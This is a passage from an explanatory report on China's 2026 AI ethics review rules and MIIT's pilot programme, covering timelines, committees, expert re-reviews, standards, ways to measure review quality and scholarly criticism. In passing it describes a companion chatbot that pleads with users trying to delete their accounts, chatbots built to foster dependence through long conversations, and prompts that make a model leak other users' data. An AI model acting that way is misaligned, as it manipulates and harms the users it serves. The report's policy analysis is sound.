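段 and colleagues report that the final rules keep the draft's ban on creating dependence and also prohibit excessive pandering to users. A provider must carry out a safety assessment when it launches the service, makes a major technical change, or reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. It must send the report to the provincial branch of the CAC. The Chengdu company would need an assessment at launch and probably another as it grew.

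This is a much better substitute for the panel than an ordinary algorithm filing because it deals directly with the main ethical risk. Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services* (2026) classifies Article 10 of the rules as a design requirement, so developers have to think about it before launch. The company could argue that ethics is plainly part of the regulation, but 段 and colleagues think the exemption applies only if the filing process itself makes ethics a condition.

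The company has not filed anything yet. On the safer reading of Article 26, it cannot use the exemption when it starts the project, though it might be able to when it later develops a new version. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026) proposes adding an advance risk assessment to the rules and considering users' mental state when deciding who needs special protection.

#### What follows for the company?

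Suppose the committee accepts the application on Monday 3 August 2026 and uses its full 30 days.

| | With re-review | With the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Committee approves the project | 2 September | 2 September |
| Sichuan province receives the application | 7 September | Not needed |
| Province's reply due | 7 October | Not needed |
| Committee makes the final decision | 12 October | Not needed |
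| Development can start | 12 October | 2 September |
| Safety assessment | At launch | At launch |

The exemption would save the company only 40 days on a product that will probably take many months to develop, while the panel could spare it a costly mistake. For example, if the company planned to reward the model for long conversations, the experts could object before anyone had trained it. The safety assessment complements this review because it examines a working product and, later, real users.

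The answer changes if the company builds the same chatbot in Chengdu only for users in Japan. The 2026 Measures still apply because the work takes place in mainland China. The rules on human-like services do not apply, because they cover only services for the public in mainland China, so the company would have no safety assessment or filing under those rules to rely on. If the chatbot is a fusion system, it has to go to the panel.

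## What provinces and cities had to do, and what they reported

A company can send a high-risk project to an expert panel only if its province is ready to convene one. The Notice dealt largely with such practical matters. It gave the provinces with pilot zones a six-month work plan made up mostly of tasks for governments.

### The calendar

SESEC gives the following timetable.

| Date in 2026 | Who | Task |
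|---|---|---|
| By 20 May | Provinces | Nominate one or two cities and submit plans for carrying out the pilot |
| 1 June to 30 November | Provinces and pilot cities | Carry out four groups of tasks |
| Every month | MIIT | Check progress, track reviews and re-reviews, and help to solve problems |
| After 30 November | Pilot cities | Submit summary reports for evaluation |

The provinces had only eleven days from the Notice's publication to pick their cities and write their plans. The short deadline probably favoured cities that already had active ethics committees or had started organising a service centre.

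SESEC mentions no rule that a nominated city had to be a pilot zone itself, so Hunan could apparently have chosen a city other than Changsha. It is also unclear what counted as a city in Beijing, Shanghai and Tianjin, which are cities with provincial rank. Shanghai might have nominated itself or a district such as Pudong.

The six-month pilot was long enough to review projects but too short to test the follow-up. Even a project on the re-review list that received final approval on 1 June would not normally need its first follow-up until 1 December, the day after the pilot ended. Cities could learn about follow-up only from projects approved before 1 June, or from committees that checked sooner than required.

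The four groups of tasks divide the work as follows.

| Action | Who does it | What should exist at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Local rules and coordination | Provinces refine the rules; cities coordinate their departments | More detailed provincial rules and a working arrangement between city departments |
| Committees and service centres | Authorities guide organisations in setting up committees and explore setting up centres | More ethics committees and, if the exploring succeeds, service centres |
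| Reviews and standards | Cities organise reviews, work on standards and try out certification; provinces run expert re-reviews | Completed reviews, at least three re-reviews, and work towards at least five standards |
| Three-tier network | MIIT, provinces and cities | Channels for sharing review results, reporting risks and issuing warnings |

### Local rules and coordination

Provinces had to refine their rules on AI ethics review. Article 34 of the 2026 Measures lets them write detailed rules without a change to the national text. A province could use these rules to settle many points the Measures leave open, such as the deadline for accepting applications, which office confirms an exemption under Article 26, what a service centre may charge, and what happens when an expert panel splits three to two.

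Cities had to improve coordination between departments. If a company developed a tutoring robot for primary schools, for example, the education bureau, the industry bureau and the local internet regulator might each ask the company for much the same papers. A city could appoint one office to collect the papers and answer questions. But the city could not approve the robot or excuse the company from a review, because the Measures give cities no such powers.

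### Committees and service centres

Chinese officials use verbs to show how firm a task is. According to Xinhua's Chinese report, *人工智能科技伦理审查与服务先导计划启动* (周, 2026), the authorities were to "guide" the building of ethics committees (指导建设) but only to "explore" building service centres (探索建设). GMT8 Press' *The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology has launched the Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a translation of a *Securities Times* item, makes the same distinction.

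Guiding companies could mean giving them a model charter, helping them find an ethicist or explaining how to register. Each organisation still has to set up and pay for its own committee. A city that explores a service centre could complete its task with a feasibility study, without opening a centre. SESEC's summary sounds firmer, though, because it lists professional institutions among the pilot's results.

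A study alone would cause trouble for the next group of tasks, because organisations without a committee were to go to local centres for their reviews. A pilot city without a centre would have had nowhere local to send its start-ups. Only a ministry or the provincial department can establish a centre, so the city could at most propose a suitable host, such as a university or a testing institute, and ask the province to act quickly.

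### Reviews and expert re-reviews

Pilot cities had to organise reviews of real AI projects using the two reference guides. Provincial authorities had to set up a procedure for expert re-reviews and conduct at least three of them during the pilot. SESEC reports no minimum number of ordinary reviews.

SESEC's wording does not settle whether each province had to conduct three. The difference is large. With the ten provinces that had a known pilot zone in May, and one or two cities in each, the possible readings give these totals:

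| Reading | Minimum number of re-reviews |
|---|---|
| Three in the whole pilot | 3 |
| Three in each province | 30 |
| Three in each pilot city | 30 to 60 |

The target is most likely three per province. SESEC makes the provincial authorities responsible for it, and under the 2026 Measures provinces and ministries convene panels. A target for each city would have assigned the work to the wrong level of government. A national total of three is possible but would make little sense, because most provinces would then have set up a procedure they did not have to use.

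Central universities and central state-owned enterprises apply to a ministry instead of a province, so their high-risk projects would presumably not help a province to reach three. For example, a brain-signal headset from Peking University would presumably not count for Beijing. Beijing could make up the number from its many private AI companies, but reaching three would be harder for a province where most of the advanced research takes place in central institutions.

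The deadlines in the Measures show how late a province could start. The table covers the case where the first review and the re-review each take the full 30 days and nobody asks for changes.

| Latest date | Step for the third re-review |
|---|---|
| 1 October | The ethics committee accepts the application |
| 31 October | The committee approves the project, and the province receives the request for re-review |
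| 30 November | The province replies, on the last day of the pilot |

Changes would make the schedule much tighter. The warehouse software in the earlier example took 66 days from submission to approval. At that pace, a company would have had to apply by 26 August to meet the target. A province that spent the summer writing its procedure could therefore miss it even if its experts worked quickly.

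MIIT also wanted to use the re-reviews to update the re-review list. Thirty cases could show that an entry is too vague or includes harmless projects. They would be much less useful for finding gaps, because a project reaches the panel only if it is on the list. A hiring model normally wouldn't, so the ministry would need to look at the ordinary reviews too to learn whether such models belong on the list.

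### Standards and certification

The target of five standards applies to the pilot as a whole. SESEC lists it with the case database among the outputs of the entire programme, not among the tasks of a province or city. If each of ten provinces had to produce five standards, there would be fifty documents on a narrow subject in six months, many of them overlapping.

SESEC writes "over 5", which in English means six or more. Chinese documents usually express such targets with 以上, which in legal usage includes the number itself, so five would probably be enough.

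The standards were to cover at least the assessment of ethical risks and the setting up of ethics committees. Cities had to involve companies, universities and other innovators in writing and testing them. One way to test a draft would be to have two committees independently apply it to the same hiring model. If one finds a low risk and the other a high one, the draft needs clearer instructions.

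SESEC does not specify what kind of standard counts towards the target. A national standard usually takes a year or more from proposal to publication. An industry association can issue a "group standard" much faster, but companies are generally free to ignore it. Six months is realistically enough time to issue five group standards, but only to draft national ones.

Pilot cities were also to try out certification of AI ethics management systems, which are the rules, roles and records that organisations use to run their reviews. A certifier might check whether the committee has enough members, whether they have been trained and whether the files show how they voted. The certificate would apply to the organisation rather than its products, so a certified company would still need a review for each new project in scope.

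SESEC does not name the certifiers or the standard they would use. If they were to use the pilot's own standard on ethics committees, the cities would have had to both write it and certify companies against it in the same six months. They could have started with a draft and treated the first certificates as a trial.

### Sharing information and warning of risks

The fourth group of tasks was to build a network linking the central government, provinces and cities. GMT8 Press lists three parts: notification of review results, reporting of ethical risks, and warnings.

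Suppose a committee in Changsha finds that a companion chatbot pleads with users who try to delete their accounts. The committee could report this to the city, the city to Hunan province, and the province to MIIT. The ministry could ask whether other provinces had seen the same behaviour and then warn all of them. A committee in Jinan would then know to test for it in the next companion chatbot it reviews.

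Under the ordinary rules, project leaders report changes in risk only to the reviewers, and committees report to the authorities only once a year, so a problem found in June could take nine months to reach a government office. The network would help only if people used it, and the summaries of the Notice give no threshold or deadline for reporting a risk. They also do not specify whether companies should report risks themselves or leave this to committees and local authorities.

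#### The national monitoring network

The Notice also provides for a national network for monitoring AI ethics risks (全国人工智能科技伦理风险监测服务网络). It has a different job from the three-tier network, which passes information between levels of government. Xinhua's Chinese report describes the monitoring network mainly as a service for the pilot cities. Its tasks are to:

- monitor ethical risks and give early warnings
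- write training materials
- hold a regular "ethics classroom" (伦理课堂)
- give the cities expert support

The training could matter more than the monitoring at first, since many committees lack members who understand both AI and ethics. Regular classes would also let reviewers from different cities compare how they judge similar projects. Xinhua's report does not name the institution that runs the network or specify who may attend the classes and what data the network monitors. The network could monitor news reports and complaints fairly easily, but monitoring how chatbots behave in private conversations would require the companies' cooperation and raise privacy problems.

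#### The case database

According to SESEC, the pilot was also meant to produce a database of ethics risk cases, as well as technical tools and model applications. Cases are useful because Article 15 lists questions for reviewers but sets no thresholds for passing. A committee deciding whether a 12-percentage-point gap between men and women is acceptable could look up how others handled a similar gap, what changes they asked for and whether those changes worked.

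A case needs to be fairly detailed to be useful, but the companies involved will want to disclose as little as possible. Removing a company's name may not conceal its identity. If a province re-reviews only three projects and one is a driverless lorry, local competitors can easily guess whose it is. SESEC does not specify who may read the database. Limiting access to registered committees and service centres would reduce the problem, but researchers and the public would then learn nothing from the database.

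MIIT's plans for 2026 to 2030 include a separate database of security vulnerabilities in AI products, according to *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查与服务实践* (胡, 2026), a Red Star News report. A vulnerability is a technical flaw, such as one that lets a prompt make a model reveal other users' data. An ethics case may involve no such flaw. For example, a chatbot that keeps lonely people talking for hours may work as its developers intended.

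### Rewards for good performers

Regions that do well in the evaluation will receive public recognition, promotion at major events, and preference in policy and funding. SESEC doesn't give funding amounts or mention any penalty for provinces that miss their targets.

The recognition may matter to a local government as much as the money. Pilot zones compete for AI companies, and an official who presents the city's ethics review at a national conference also advertises the city. SESEC's summary does not include the criteria for doing well. These criteria matter because MIIT bases its evaluation on summary reports that the cities write themselves, although the ministry can compare the reports with what it learned from its monthly checks.

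### Whether companies got new duties

The other accounts of the Notice do not support MLex's description of the pilot as a new requirement for companies. In SESEC's summary, provinces, cities and MIIT have the tasks, and authorities direct companies to a service centre or invite them to help with standards. GMT8 Press writes of "guiding" companies to set up committees, which matches the Chinese verb in Xinhua's report.

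Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology launched pilot programme for ethics review* (2026) lists companies among those the pilot applies to. This is correct in that their projects are under review, but it does not show that the Notice created the duty.

The Notice therefore appears to organise work under the 2026 Measures without adding to companies' legal duties. The table compares a company in a pilot city with one elsewhere in mainland China.

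| | In a pilot city | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics review of projects in scope | Required | Required |
| Expert re-review of projects on the re-review list | Required, unless exempt | Required, unless exempt |
| Ethics committee | Required if the research is sensitive; officials offer guidance | Required if the research is sensitive |
| Help with writing and testing standards | The city may ask for it | Possible through the usual standards bodies |
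| Certification | Voluntary; the city may offer a trial | Voluntary |

MLex's description is more accurate in practice than in law. A company that had never heard of the Measures might first learn of its duty from a pilot city's officials, and would then think the pilot had created it. Companies may also find it hard to refuse requests for help, and most will provide a test case if the city government asking for it also decides on subsidies and land.

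MLex also wrote that reviews would take place "across key industries". SESEC, Xinhua and GMT8 Press do not mention any limit to particular industries, and the Measures do not set one, so a company that makes games or toys could still be covered by the pilot.

### The public record

On 26 August, MIIT vice minister Xin Guobin said at a press conference that several cities were working on ethics review. This is the only known official progress report. Neither Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026) nor the longer report by 胡 names a city or gives the number of reviews.

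The press conference took place on day 87 of the 183-day pilot. By then, MIIT should have had results from at least two monthly checks. Some re-reviews could also have been complete, since a project that a committee accepted on 1 June would have had the panel's answer by 31 July if everyone met the deadlines. But the press conference covered many areas of industrial policy, from robots to 6G, so the lack of detail about the pilot is only weak evidence that it was going badly.

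The nearly 200 standards in Xinhua's headline are key standards for AI of every kind, not a result of the pilot, which was less than three months old. 胡 also reports that many countries had responded well to a recent Chinese plan for international AI ethics governance (《国际人工智能伦理治理行动计划》). Neither report links this diplomatic work to the work in the pilot cities.

Searches found no list of pilot cities, no service centre opened under the pilot, no count of reviews or re-reviews, and no standard credited to the pilot. Hangzhou and Shenzhen were the only cities searched by name, and the searches did not fully cover the period since November, so they may well have missed local announcements.

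The list of pilot zones shows which provinces were eligible in May, but not which cities they chose. Guangdong, for example, has two zones and could nominate up to two cities. Guangzhou and Shenzhen are obvious candidates, but the province was free to nominate only one.

More records are due in the coming months. If a committee gives final approval on 30 November to a project on the re-review list, the organisation has until 30 December to register it on the national platform. Committees' annual reports for 2026 are due by 31 March 2027. The registrations and reports go to the authorities, who could use them to check the cities' summary reports. Committees do not have to publish their decisions, so people outside government will mostly depend on what MIIT and the cities choose to release.

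## How to tell a working review from a formality

The pilot's easiest results to report are the numbers of committees, standards and expert re-reviews, but a city can reach these targets without any AI project changing. A company can register a seven-member committee that meets once a year and approves everything. A trade association can issue a standard that no reviewer uses. A province can complete its re-reviews with three cautiously designed projects that any panel would pass.

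### Committees on paper

The figures can be far apart, as a survey from the first year of the 2023 Measures shows. *创新主体科技伦理治理能力建设* (夏, 王 and 葛, 2026) analysed answers collected from 313 Chinese organisations between May and July 2024. All had run state-funded projects in biomedicine or public health, so the companies among them are not a sample of AI developers.

| | Organisations | With an ethics committee | Committees below the minimum of seven members |
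|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals and other health institutions | 53 | 53 (100%) | 0 |
| Universities | 99 | 86 (87%) | 10 |
| Research institutes | 72 | 56 (78%) | 9 |
| Companies | 89 | 17 (19%) | 13 |

Only four of the 89 companies had a committee of the size the law requires, yet 84 said they assessed the risks of their research and 67 said they monitored ethical risks. Only 47 had any rules on research ethics, so at least 37 of the companies that reported assessing risks had none. They may have counted ordinary safety checks. Most of the people who answered were in charge of ethics at their organisation, which gave them a reason to describe its work favourably.

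The hospitals' perfect score doesn't prove their reviews are good either. 周, 孙 and 周 wrote in 2024 that many Chinese research institutions rushed reviews to meet funding deadlines. Their committees approved the paperwork without examining the substance, and some projects never had a proper review even after they were funded. The article is a commentary and does not count such cases. 周, 孙 and 周 also warn that private hospitals, blood banks and smaller clinics often lag behind, so the 53 institutions in the survey probably make the health sector look better than it is.

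### Better measures

Someone judging a review from outside needs figures that depend on what reviewers do with a project. Each figure below can mislead on its own, so it makes sense to read them together.

| Measure | What to count | How the figure can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Projects changed | Share of applications that reviewers send back or refuse | Reviewers can ask for trivial changes |
| Timing of discovery | Serious problems fixed after review, compared with those that appear after release | A city that ignores complaints hears of few problems |
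| Reasons | Share of decisions with a public summary of the main risk and the changes required | Companies can publish stock phrases |
| Consistency | How often two committees decide the same way on the same application | Committees that approve everything always agree |
| Burden on small firms | Days from submission to decision, staff hours and fees, by company size | A committee that reads nothing is fast and cheap |

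#### How many projects should change?

Stanford University's experience gives a rough idea of what a working review looks like. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the first year of the university's Ethics and Society Review. American review boards for research on people do not consider the long-term effects of the results on society, so most AI projects at Stanford were not reviewed. The new panel filled that gap with the help of an AI institute, which withheld grant money until applicants had completed the review.

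Each applicant wrote a short statement of the project's main risks to society and explained how the design would reduce them. After the usual scientific assessment, researchers from fields such as computer science, philosophy, medicine and anthropology read the statements for the projects the institute wanted to fund. These reviewers could raise further risks, suggest collaborators and ask for changes. The institute still made the final funding decisions.

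The panel reviewed 41 proposals. It went back to the applicants at least once on all the large grants and on 29 per cent of the small "seed" grants. In the 35 seed grants analysed more closely, the panel most often raised harm to minorities, the lack of a role for affected groups in the research, harmful uses of the technology, and data that did not represent the people concerned. In a later survey, 58 per cent of the researchers said the review had influenced their design, and all were willing to go through it again.

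This is encouraging, but "influenced" may mean anything from a new dataset to an extra paragraph. The study had no comparison group, and the people who ran the review also wrote the paper, although outsiders conducted the interviews. MIIT could get firmer evidence by comparing each application as first submitted with the version the committee approved. It should count changes to the data, the model, the intended users or the safeguards separately from changes in wording.

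Chinese companies' projects are different from Stanford's, so its 29 per cent shouldn't be a target for them. But if a city's committees approve 99 of 100 applications unchanged, they should have to explain why. The applicants may have received good advice before submitting, and earlier drafts of the applications would be evidence of that.

#### When do the problems come to light?

Suppose a city learns of 30 serious problems in its companies' chatbots over two years. Reviewers found 21 of them (70 per cent) in time for the developers to fix them, and the other nine appeared after release.

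Each of the nine failures can be checked against its review file. If the file mentions the problem, the committee saw the risk but accepted a safeguard that did not work, so better safeguards would help. If the file does not mention it, either the committee missed it or the product changed after approval. Better reviewers would help with missed problems, and more frequent follow-up would help with later changes.

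#### Do committees agree?

Raw agreement is a poor measure when most projects pass. Suppose two committees each judge the same 100 applications, and each approves 90 and sends back ten. If they chose at random, they would still agree on about 82:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

Cohen's kappa is a common statistic that corrects for chance agreement. It subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then divides the result by the largest possible improvement on chance. A value of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

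- The committees agree on 84 applications: (0.84 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.11
- The committees agree on 96 applications: (0.96 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.78

If two committees each send back ten of the same 100 projects and agree on 84 decisions, only two projects are sent back by both. If they agree on 96, eight are sent back by both. At the lower level of agreement, whether an applicant's project is sent back would depend largely on which committee happened to review it.

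Few committees have time for 100 extra cases. MIIT could start with ten invented applications and hide a known flaw in five of them, such as a hiring model tested only on men. Ten cases are too few for a reliable kappa, but they would quickly expose a committee that approves everything. Because the flaws are known, the test would also distinguish correct agreement from shared mistakes.

Such a test is needed. 周, 孙 and 周 expected expert panels to apply different standards, so that some would pass risky projects and others would stop harmless ones. When 夏, 王 and 葛 visited organisations for their survey, some said that standards of review varied.

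#### What does it cost a small firm?

A fair measure of delay starts on the day the company first submits its papers, not the day they are accepted. It should include every round of revision and show the slowest cases as well as the average. It should also count applicants who give up, because their wait would otherwise go unrecorded.

An ethics review takes up a larger share of staff time at a small firm. If an application takes 80 hours, a ten-person start-up with a 40-hour week loses a fifth of one week's work, while a company with 1,000 employees loses 0.2 per cent. A service centre that cut the start-up's time to 30 hours, and still found the flaws in its product, would help small firms more than a new standard would.

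### Five ways a review can fail

#### Members who depend on their employer

SenseTime, an AI company listed in Hong Kong, describes its ethics review in a brochure, *商汤科技AI伦理与治理*. According to SenseTime (2025), a company vice-president chairs the ethics committee, which includes executives and outside experts and can reject a planned product, halt one in development or withdraw one from the market. The brochure has two pages of awards but does not give the number of products the committee has rejected, halted or withdrawn.

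Studies of technology companies explain why formal powers may go unused. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) found that many companies had published principles but relatively few had made lasting changes. The full study, *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), used 25 interviews, mostly with people who worked on responsible AI at large firms. *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (University of Manchester, 2026), also based on interviews, reports that engineers readily recognised problems such as unfair automated decisions, but many lacked the authority, incentives and support to act.

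Defenders of internal review can answer that a vice-president can stop a product, while an outside professor could only complain. This is a good argument for having a senior manager on the committee, but a weaker one for letting that manager run it. Chinese committees also have a legal role, unlike many of the voluntary programmes that Ali and colleagues studied.

The employer probably has too much influence over the committee if outside members often object and are always outvoted, or if the committee sends back minor tools but never the company's main product. *Human participants in AI research* (2023) recommends that independent review groups include community representatives as well as scientists and people who know research ethics. At the logistics company in Wuhan, a warehouse worker from another firm could serve as a community representative without risking their job.

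#### Too little knowledge of the technology

A committee needs enough expertise to question the projects it reviews. The *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022), a collection of management and engineering practices, named missing expertise as a weakness of AI ethics committees. In China, committees may also lack expertise outside technology. 夏, 王 and 葛 found too few members from ethics, law and sociology at universities, institutes and companies. More than 80 per cent of the organisations had held ethics training, but it usually consisted of lectures and reading official documents, and lacked practice reviews and simulated cases.

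Committees can borrow experts. 周, 孙 and 周 report that Sichuan's science department has asked institutions to nominate specialists for a provincial pool. Candidates need a doctorate or a senior professional title, among other things, and those with experience or training in ethics review have priority. Such a pool can help a small committee quickly, provided that it includes people who have built or tested the kind of system under review, because a senior title in medicine, for example, does not qualify someone to judge a language model.

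The minutes can show whether a committee understands the system under review. If its members understand a companion chatbot, they will ask what behaviour the training rewards and notice if the answer makes no sense. Otherwise, they will ask whether the company "attaches importance to ethics" and accept a yes.

#### Review after the design is fixed

Bernstein and colleagues wanted their panel to see projects before researchers had settled on the data, the model and the people they would consult. 周, 孙 and 周 note that drug companies in China mostly rely on hospitals for ethics review, and that hospitals concentrate on clinical trials, so it is unclear whether anyone reviews the earlier laboratory stage. They also criticise institutions for caring more about the speed of a review than its quality, and for neglecting projects after the first approval.

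On paper, China's AI rules avoid late review by requiring approval before work starts. SenseTime goes further and checks projects at the start, before release and after sale. Staff first complete a questionnaire, and the ethics team then assigns one of five risk grades, from E0 to E4. A product graded E4 must be changed or stopped. After release, the team monitors all E3 products and some E2 products. Late checks are also useful, because some risks appear only once people use a product.

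An evaluator can check whether a review came early by comparing the application date with the date the company began training the model or signed its first customer. The changes that reviewers request are another clue to the timing, because a committee that sees a project too late to ask for different training data tends to request only a warning label.

#### Projects split or described to avoid the list

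A company that wants to avoid the expert panel could split a companion chatbot into three projects: a language model, a memory function and a voice. None of the three sounds like a system that strongly affects emotions. The company could also keep the chatbot as one project and call it a "lifestyle assistant".

周, 孙 and 周 consider it unrealistic to rely on researchers and their institutions to report the projects that need re-review. They write that some researchers deliberately avoid reviews and that badly managed institutions report late or not at all. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) described a similar problem in research funding, arguing that grant applicants had little reason to mention possible harms because funders asked mainly about benefits. Chinese applicants do have to assess risks, but describing more serious risks may create more work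 for them.

Many mistakes may be honest. Companies told CCID that they wanted a clearer definition of services with "public opinion attributes and social mobilisation capacity". This is the CAC's test for filing, and it resembles an entry on the re-review list. Clearer rules would help these companies and make it harder for dishonest ones to claim they were confused. However, CCID has suggested linking a company's ethics governance to financing and government procurement, which could tempt more companies to play down their risks.

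The authorities can look for missing projects by comparing the projects on the national registration platform with new products and CAC filings. If a province has 40 new companion apps and no registered project of that kind, someone should ask why. An exemption from the panel would not normally explain the gap. Anyone judging the review can also look for small applications from one team that share a model, a budget or a launch date.

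#### Secrecy

Outsiders can do little of this checking without access to the review files. Some organisations told 夏, 王 and 葛 that review procedures were not transparent. Only 55 of the 313 organisations in the survey had discussed ethics governance with a social organisation, such as a professional association, and only one of those 55 was a company. The survey also found no established way for the public to take part.

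Companies can reasonably object to publishing everything, since this could expose trade secrets and might lead applicants to hide weaknesses. 周, 孙 and 周 call for stricter rules on confidentiality and conflicts of interest in expert re-reviews.

A committee could keep a product's details secret and still publish a short summary of its review some months after the decision. For example: "The main risk of this companion chatbot for adults is that users withdraw from friends. The developer removed the reward for longer conversations." An independent auditor could read the full file and confirm that the summary is fair. SenseTime plans to publish reports on its ethics review in 2026 or 2027. They will be most useful if they include refusals and changes, so that readers can tell whether the five grades make any difference.

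### What scholars and analysts make of the rules

There is a good case that the 2026 Measures support industry. A company that discovers a serious ethical problem after launch may lose its investment, while an early review costs little by comparison. 周, 孙 and 周 warn that ignoring ethics can lead to higher costs, delays and even bankruptcy. Geopolitechs describes the service centres as the most distinctive part of the system because they turn ethics into "a capability that can be provided and outsourced". A start-up could then buy expertise that only large companies can afford to employ. These benefits depend on the centres being competent and affordable, but the pilot had not yet produced public evidence that they were.

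A second group welcomes the rules on principle. In an article on the 2025 draft, the *Xinmin Evening News* presented building ethics into both the organisation and the technology as a distinctively Chinese approach to regulating AI. 周, 孙 and 周 argued that, with the list of high-risk projects in the 2023 Measures, China was moving from a system in which institutions judged themselves to one in which experts and the public had a say. Experts do have a say, at least in projects that reach a panel, but the public still has no place in the review.

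The sharpest criticism from a Chinese scholar came before the 2026 Measures. In *人工智能科技伦理审查制度的体系化建构*, 赵 (2025), a law scholar at Beihang University in Beijing, argues that ethics review in China has become an empty formality because nobody has settled what it is for. In 赵's view, ethics review rests on social norms that the state cannot enforce like law, so it should judge whether an innovation is reasonable and leave legality to others. 赵 would require review committees only in sensitive fields, and the authorities would use their findings, along with security assessments, to decide on further measures. Fewer reviews with real consequences could well be better than thousands without any. The 2026 Measures keep the sensitivity test but do not give the committees' findings this wider role.

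Even CCID, which advises MIIT, says that treating ethics review as a formality is one cause of the loss of human control over AI, one of the five risks it identifies. Its example is a review that ignores how AI affects people's sense of being in charge.

The harshest interpretation is that the system exists mainly to control public opinion, by giving the state an early look at technology that could spread unwelcome ideas. The re-review list includes software that can steer "social consciousness" but leaves out biased hiring tools, and the authorities choose the experts. Geopolitechs notes that the design preserves "the state's ultimate supervisory authority" and stresses controllability more than Western frameworks do.

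Article 26 is the best argument against the view that the ethics panels are meant to censor, because a government with that aim would hardly have let many of these services skip the panel. The CAC already has stronger tools for censorship. A more plausible danger is that committees will spend their time on political sensitivity, where a mistake could hurt the company most, and too little on lonely users or overworked drivers. The types of risk that committees raise in their decisions would show whether this happens.

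Much of this debate rests on legal texts and opinions. 王 (2026), a doctoral researcher at Tsinghua University, calls for more empirical work on the ethics of science and technology. The pilot's files would be a good place to start if MIIT lets researchers read them.

### What ethics review does not reach

A committee reviews one project at a time, so it can miss harms that add up across many projects. It may rightly approve a program that lets a call centre cut ten jobs. If 1,000 companies build similar programs, 10,000 jobs may be lost without any committee having considered the total.

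An ethics committee also has little power over people who misuse a finished product or bring in one from abroad. It can ask a developer to make misuse harder, but it cannot stop a foreign intelligence service. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, focused on such threats in an article for a CAC magazine. According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), he warned of political rumours made with generative AI, automated cyberattacks, and users who enter sensitive data into foreign AI products. He wrote that AI was outpacing laws and ethical standards, and called for a supervision platform, stronger security reviews and specific legislation.

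Standard tests could make up for some of the committees' technical weaknesses. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that a research centre under MIIT began recruiting companies and experts in July 2026 to build a safety benchmark for generative AI. The plan covers 31 risks and six areas: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. Automated attacks and stress tests would look for false statements, data leaks and ways around a model's safeguards, and people would oversee the results.

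A committee could ask for a model's benchmark scores and compare them with those of similar systems. But the benchmark can only be run on a working model, so the scores would come too late for the first review. A good score also wouldn't settle whether a product should exist or who might become dependent on it. If committees start to approve every model above a certain score, the review will become more of a formality.

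Local laws may reach further. *AI立法地方探路* (张, 张 and 李, 2026), an article in the state magazine *Liaowang*, describes several bills still under debate in mid-October. Jiangsu, Nanjing, Suzhou, Wuxi and Xiamen had begun formal readings, and Guangzhou was preparing for a third reading. Hangzhou and Guangdong had asked the public for comments.

Several of the bills deal with problems that ethics review leaves open:

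- **Explanations.** Jiangsu's bill would make AI providers explain, on request, decisions that affect people's rights in fields such as health care, finance and public administration. An ethics committee can only ask for an explainable design, whereas this rule would give the affected person a claim.
- **Jobs.** The Nanjing and Hangzhou bills would have labour authorities monitor the effect of AI on employment. Hangzhou's also targets companies that use AI as a pretext for abusive layoffs.
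- **Uncertain technology.** Both cities would allow limited trials of new products whose risks are still unclear. Reviewers could then judge evidence from real use before a product reaches everyone.

The bills also combine ethics review with security assessments, algorithm filing and content labels. They could strengthen the review, because local regulations, unlike the 2026 Measures, can create fines. A province could then fine a company for skipping its review even if nobody has yet been harmed.
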